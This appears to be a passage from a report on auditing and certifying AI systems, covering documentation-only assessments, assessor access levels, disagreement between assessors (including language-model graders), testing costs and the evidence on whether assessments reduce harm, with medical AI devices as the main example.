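The list is useful because it comes from real products and includes several faults that an assessor would miss without examining the data or the model's errors. However, Schweighofer and colleagues don't say how many systems they audited, how many failed or how common each mistake was. TÜV AUSTRIA's certificate is not part of an accredited scheme and doesn't replace the official assessment under the AI Act.

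### Documents without tests

Autischer and colleagues found in 2025 that the Fraunhofer catalogue focuses on documentation and never deals directly with a system's code. Documents alone might therefore be enough for a certificate, which helps companies protect trade secrets. But an assessor who reads only documents relies on the developer to have looked for the right problems.

The catalogue's detail makes it hard to overlook a topic, but it also contains near-duplicate questions, takes a lot of time and gives little guidance on how to answer. One alternative, TÜV AUSTRIA's catalogue, is more technical, but the company has not published all of it. Another, from European public audit institutions, groups related questions together, which might save time, but it seems to require more expertise in AI.

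An assessor's access limits what they can test, and Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access. With black-box access, the assessor can submit inputs and see outputs, which is enough to measure the lesion classifier's sensitivity on new photographs. With white-box access, the assessor can also examine the model's internal calculations. "Outside-the-box" access covers code, data and development records, and an assessor needs it to check whether the same patients appeared in the training and test data.

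The same study, from October 2026, tried to establish what any robustness audit should cover. Owotogbe and colleagues derived 43 requirements from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. The practitioners agreed with the requirements in about 81% of the 5,504 ratings. Their comments led to a 44th requirement, on parts of a system that outside suppliers control. The survey shows that the list seems sensible to people in the field. Nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real audits, so it is unknown whether auditors who use them find more faults.

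Tests are also often missing for products already on sale. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found clinical performance studies for only half of the AI devices it examined. For a quarter of the devices, the documents stated that no such study had been done. Most of the studies used past data, 2% were randomised trials, and fewer than a third gave separate results for men and women.

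### Whether assessors agree

The published reports on the emotion-recognition and Zurich trials include no measure of what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls "inter-rater reliability", the extent to which auditors reach the same conclusions from the same evidence. This matters because, if two competent assessors can reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence, a certificate partly reflects who issued it.

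Assessors can disagree before testing begins. Schweighofer and colleagues acknowledge that people will interpret even a careful definition of the application domain slightly differently. They suggest using how an "average informed user" would understand the definition, similar to the average consumer in product liability cases. This gives assessors a common reference point, but they still have to agree on what such a user would think.

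*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) measured agreement between AI assessors by having three language models check the same 300 solutions to science problems for improper shortcuts. Two flagged about 26% of the solutions and the third flagged 46%. If the highest acceptable share were 30%, the verdict would depend on which model did the assessment. A majority vote flagged 29.5%, just under that limit.

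Models disagreed more when they had to grade qualities on a scale. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) had two models use the same rubric to score answers from 0 to 4 on each of eight qualities. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa, was 0.42 for caution, 0.13 for language about equity and −0.35 for technical detail, which is worse than chance. Sharing a rubric was not enough to make the models agree, because they applied different standards to the same words.

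Human certifiers may agree more or less than these models do. A certification body could find out by giving one complete file to several assessors who work separately. If the assessors disagreed, it could check whether they had rated the risk differently, chosen different pass marks or interpreted the same result in different ways.

### Time and cost

Published costs are rare and hard to compare. ZHAW's *certAInty* project page lists a budget of 753,657 Swiss francs for developing and testing the scheme from November 2022 to December 2024, which doesn't show what a customer would pay for one assessment.

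Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot gives a rough idea of the effort needed for testing alone. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the pilot matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. It began in February 2025, and its findings came out that May. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* puts the work at "hundreds of hours". If that covers all 17 applications, it comes to tens of hours for each. A complete assessment would take longer, because it also includes the risk rating, the documentation and a study of how people use the system.

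Automation can reduce the repetitive work. The Zurich team's software reruns its tests whenever the model's code or data change. But the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that the organisers of the Singapore pilot found human experts essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting results. Much of the cost of assessing the lesion classifier would probably come from confirming diagnoses and paying dermatologists to take part in reader studies.

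### Whether assessments prevent harm

No study appears to have shown that systems that do well in a complete trustworthiness assessment cause fewer harms in use. The closest evidence comes from recalls of medical devices in the United States. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* reports that missing information on clinical performance studies was one of the most significant factors associated with a higher risk of recall.

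This fits the idea that testing prevents problems but doesn't prove it, because companies that provide little information about their studies may also be less careful in other ways. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a careful manufacturer may recall a device before it injures anyone, and a dangerous device may stay on the market because nobody monitors it. A clinical performance study is also only one part of a complete assessment.

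Direct evidence would require data on what happens to patients, which few studies collect. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* gives the figures in its title. Most of these devices reached the market through a procedure called 510(k), which doesn't require prospective tests on people, as *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* explains.

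A study of lesion classifiers would be demanding but possible. Suppose clinics miss 1.5% of cancers when they use unassessed programs and 1% when they use assessed ones. Researchers would need about 7,700 cancers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The clinic in the running example would take nearly four years to see that many, so several clinics would have to take part. The study would also need many different programs, because comparing only two couldn't separate the effect of the assessment from the developers' skill.

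Developers who volunteer for an assessment are probably more careful than those who don't, which would make assessments look more effective than they are. Mandatory assessment reduces this problem. Researchers could compare missed cancers before and after the AI Act's requirements begin to apply to medical devices in August 2028, although other changes in care would complicate the comparison. Clinics would have to start recording the cancers they miss well before then.
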